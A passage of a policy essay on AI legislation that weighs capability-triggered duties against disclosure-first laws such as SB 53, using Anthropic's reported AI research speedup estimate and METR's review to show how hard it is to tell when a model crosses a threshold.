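Legislators could also write strict duties now but apply them only when a model reaches a measured level of ability, such as giving novices substantial help with a biological weapon. If the fears prove wrong, this design costs companies the least, because they pay for testing but the strict duties never start. It also addresses the complaint that legislators are guessing about the future. But it fails if nobody can tell when a model has reached that level.

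Anthropic's experience shows how hard it can be to tell whether AI has crossed a threshold. The company has a voluntary early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In August 2026 it reported publicly that AI had made its research much faster, but by a factor of less than two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its best estimate just below two in a private version of the report, but called it plausible that the true factor was above two. One of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

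The difference between 1.97 and 2 is scientifically meaningless, but under a law it could decide whether a company had to stop a release, and the company itself would have done the measuring. This problem may get worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. A legislature could reduce the risk by applying the duties once a developer can no longer show that a model is below the threshold. That would cover more of the dangerous models, but it would also burden some safe ones.

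The last design requires disclosure first and leaves restrictions for later, which is roughly what SB 53 does. If the fears are wrong, large developers have spent money on reports and perhaps revealed a few things they wanted to keep private. If the fears are right, the government can learn about a dangerous model from the disclosures, but it needs another law to stop the company from using it, and the table above shows how long that can take.

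Disclosure therefore works best when combined with duties already in law. Suppose a law passed in 2027 requires reports immediately, but requires outside approval for a release only after an independent evaluator finds a specified ability. When evidence of that ability appears, no new bill is needed, so the delay shrinks from a year or more to the time the evaluator takes to decide. If no such evidence appears, the burden of the law is mostly paperwork.

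Such a law would still need someone outside the company to make the finding, with the right to act on confidential evidence. METR saw a great deal at Anthropic but could not publish most of what it found most informative. Anthropic's reason had some merit, since publishing the details might help competitors speed up too. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could read the same evidence, if it employed enough people who understood it.
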